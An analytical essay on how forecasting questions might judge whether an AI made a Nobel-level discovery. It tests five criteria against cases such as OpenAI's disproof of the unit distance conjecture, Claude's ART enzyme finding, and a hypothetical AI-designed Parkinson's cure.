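| AlphaFold | No | No | No | No | No | Recipient for A and B, autonomy for C and D, no reward on offer for E |
| Unit distance disproof | No | No | No | No | No | Subject for A to D, size of the reward for E |
| Riemann proof | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Subject for A to D, autonomy for E |
| Viral enzyme system | No | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | No | Mostly importance |
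| Hypothetical cure | No | No | Yes | Not yet | No | Recipient for A, B and D |

The only yes goes to the discovery that hasn't happened.

AlphaFold fails C and D because people came up with the method. Its Nobel Prize honoured people for building an AI, which A and B both exclude. C and D also set a deadline but no starting date, so a forecaster could argue, as traders on Manifold did about AlphaFold, that an old result already counts. C and D should both require the discovery to appear after the question opens.

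The Riemann proof meets every part of E except perhaps the autonomy condition. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting, and examiners would have to decide whether that setting was the main idea. They would need complete logs, but he has published only a rough timeline.

### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

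OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Some circles pass through many of these points, and he took the radius of such a circle as his unit. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of number systems, each with more dimensions than the last. In each system it found many numbers that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point moves the point by exactly one unit in each coordinate. Each coordinate is a plane, so keeping just one gives a flat arrangement with all those unit distances intact.

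The exponent stays above 1 because each step up in dimension multiplies the number of pairs by a larger factor than the number of points. Suppose, for illustration, that the factors are 107 for pairs and 100 for points. After f steps there are 107^f pairs and 100^f points, so the number of pairs is the number of points raised to the power log 107 / log 100, or about 1.015, however large f gets.

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company says it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, with a comment from each mathematician. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people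 then improved the exposition. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture.

This is the best example of autonomy among the four. The condition allows people to choose the problem and edit a finished proof. But it also requires the system to rank the finding among its ten best results before anyone tests it, and there is no evidence that the model did this. Ranking makes little sense for one proof of one stated problem, so the requirement should apply only when an AI offers several candidate answers to the same question. The examiners would also need the complete record of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI has published only an abridged version.

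The mathematicians' comments reveal another weakness in the condition. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample, which hardly anyone was doing. Generalising Erdős's grid is the obvious next step. Will Sawin's hint is to try number systems of increasing dimension while keeping the primes involved small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short even if an expert needed a few more hints.

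The autonomy condition allows people three suggestions, as long as none supplies the main idea. Someone could give an AI these three hints and argue that no single one was the main idea, though together they come close. The condition should bar suggestions that supply the main idea "separately or together". The model seems to have received none in this case.

The nine were impressed by the result's importance, with reservations. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation and thought no earlier AI proof came close. Noga Alon called it an outstanding achievement. Daniel Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal two months later, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed to find one.

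Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in this kind of geometry than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also conceded in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented something fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the same expertise as the nine could have found the counterexample if someone had given them a reason to look. She also complained that the model's paper didn't properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas.

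Wood's first point matters less than Bloom's for judging importance, because people other than the winners could have made many prizewinning discoveries. The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so even going by Gowers's praise, the result is below the level of a Nobel. OpenAI also picked the nine reviewers, and Wording C wouldn't let a company pick its jurors.

Later work has mostly favored the result. The nine's simplified version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114, and Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, describes an upsurge of interest that led him to release his own unfinished work on the upper limit. That limit, an exponent of 4/3, has stood since 1984. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof that assumes two older theorems. However,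 Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two related problems, so it may be less widely useful than its admirers hoped.

None of this affects the verdicts, because wordings A to D leave out mathematics. E includes it but requires a reward of at least $1 million, and Erdős had offered $500. So the clearest case of an AI solving a famous problem alone fails all five reasonable-looking criteria, for reasons unrelated to the proof.

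A drafter could repair E by also accepting problems that an independent expert had listed as especially important before the question opened. Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, a month before the announcement, and the unit distance problem was on it. But this change would lower the significance threshold far below a Millennium Prize problem, so it would be better as a separate question.

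### The enzymes that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

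One report described a system, now called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that researchers had already identified, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists have adapted for gene editing. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell. Nobody knows what the RNA does, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

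Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that he had seen the pattern first. He used Claude heavily during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept drafts and analyses of these systems in a private account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they have studied the structures since 2022. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that people gave the search more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

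Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to a New York Times story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings, because Mestre's is unpublished.

Wording C has no rule for this. If Claude never had access to Mestre's drafts, it made the discovery independently, and Anthropic was first to publish. If Claude did have access, a human may have supplied the main idea. Under C, an unpublished human finding should disqualify an AI's discovery only if the system or its operators had access to that finding. Examiners could test whether the discovery depended on the drafts by running the search again with a model whose training ended before Mestre's first upload. A failure would prove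 little, since the older model might be worse at biology.

Even without Mestre, ART might not meet the autonomy condition. The condition requires the AI to design at least 90% of the experiments, and Anthropic describes the laboratory work as the part its people did. If they also designed it, ART fails. ART also had to be among the ten best of the 20 reports, so examiners would need to check whether Claude ranked them.

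*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives unusually good evidence about who noticed the repeats. The session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the pattern, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Historians usually can't learn this much about a human's moment of insight. The evidence doesn't show how much expert judgement went into setting up the search, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

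Under C, however, the answer is "not yet", because the work's importance has not been established. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called it "genuinely intriguing", which is much weaker than comparing it with a Nobel. For comparison, his own laboratory found another family of CRISPR-like systems, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria, and the McGovern Institute explains that their repeats encode an RNA guide. There is still no such explanation for ART.

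The history of CRISPR suggests waiting before judging whether a discovery is major. Francisco Mojica noticed similar DNA repeats in microbes from a Spanish salt marsh. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Francisco Mojica, the scientist who first discovered CRISPR* (2018), he generously credited the many people who later turned them into a tool. Genetic Literacy Project's *When CRISPR gene editing debuted ten years ago almost nobody noticed* (2022) describes how even the 2012 paper on the tool attracted little attention at first. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who co-wrote that paper, won the chemistry prize eight years later, but Mojica didn't share it.

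If somebody turned ART into a better gene editor in 2035, C's jurors would still have until the end of 2045 to vote on Claude's paper, and they would have to decide whether the important discovery was the pattern or the editor. The chemistry committee honoured the editor for CRISPR, and C should follow that precedent by requiring jurors to judge only what the AI's own publication established. Otherwise an AI could get credit for decades of other people's work on something it happened to notice.

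Anthropic's page still described ART's function as unknown after an update on 28 October. B and D also remain open, because a committee could in principle honour the work by 2040. A fails for the usual reason, and nobody had offered a $1 million prize for an enzyme.

### A cure that nobody discovered

Suppose that in 2032 a hospital asks an AI system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease and gives it no further advice. The AI identifies a previously unknown process that kills nerve cells, designs a drug to stop it and ranks this drug first among its proposals. A contract laboratory makes the drug to the AI's instructions. Doctors test it in a trial that the AI designed, and most patients recover. The full results appear in early 2034.

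C's jurors can vote from early 2036, and they would almost certainly approve a cure for a major disease. The autonomy condition might still cause an argument, because regulators usually ask for changes to a trial, and those changes could bring the AI's share of the design below 90%. The condition should exclude changes that people make for safety.

It is much less clear who could receive a Nobel. The hospital's director wrote one sentence, and the chemists and doctors followed instructions. The AI's developers built a general system and may never have thought about Parkinson's. None of them is "the person who" made the discovery, and the AI can't be either, so the medicine committee might have nobody to propose.

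The unit distance paper already has this problem. Its only author is OpenAI, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes. The blog names Lijie Chen as the person who used the model and two colleagues as the people who checked the proof. If mathematics had a Nobel, a committee would have to choose among people who had supplied none of the ideas.

The Nobel Assembly could try to get around this by honouring the hospital as an institution, but B requires people to win. It could also honour the director for thinking of using an AI, much as the Academy honoured Halzen for his idea of a detector in the ice. But to justify that prize, the Assembly would have to present the cure in its documents mainly as the director's achievement, and B would still resolve as no.

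B's chance of resolving as yes depends on how much of the work the AI did. The numbers below are made up and apply to a discovery that is important enough to win.

| AI's share of the work | People win the prize | If they do, the documents credit mainly the AI | B resolves yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

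On these figures, B is most likely to resolve as yes when the AI did somewhat more than half of the work. B would nearly always miss the cure, the clearest success of the five cases. A would also miss it unless the Nobel rules changed.

D has a slightly better chance. The Breakthrough Prize Foundation could honour the whole trial team, and D doesn't require the foundation to mention the AI. But it would be giving $3 million to people for following instructions, and might prefer to honour somebody else.

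### Signs that a criterion is failing

The verdicts under the five wordings differ most for the cure, because A, B and D all depend in some way on who gets the prize and C does not. For the Riemann proof, E differs from the others because it covers mathematics. Extending D to the Breakthrough Prize in mathematics would change its verdict on the proof to "not yet", and autonomy would then be the main obstacle under both D and E.

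A criterion works badly if its judges spend their time arguing about who should get the medal. If the panel on the Parkinson's cure is debating whether the hospital's director deserves a share, its members probably agree about what the AI did, and forecasters will learn nothing more about that from the outcome. An argument about autonomy can look similar but is worth having, because if Alpöge supplied the main idea of the Riemann proof, the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do.

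It's also a bad sign if a criterion resolves as yes and no scientist is surprised. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that AI agents now solve several decades-old Erdős problems a month. A question about whether AI would solve "an Erdős problem" in 2027 would therefore be nearly worthless, even though some of these problems are very hard. The Riemann proof easily passes this test, since Yates wrote that Alpöge's understated announcement sent shivers down his spine.

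How surprising a discovery seems depends on when you ask people. By 2036, many doctors may expect AI to cure diseases, so the Parkinson's drug might not surprise them. The drafter should therefore ask a dozen scientists for their probabilities when the question opens, and later compare the result with those estimates.

The scientists also need to know exactly what happened. Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his worldview and wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, and was relieved.
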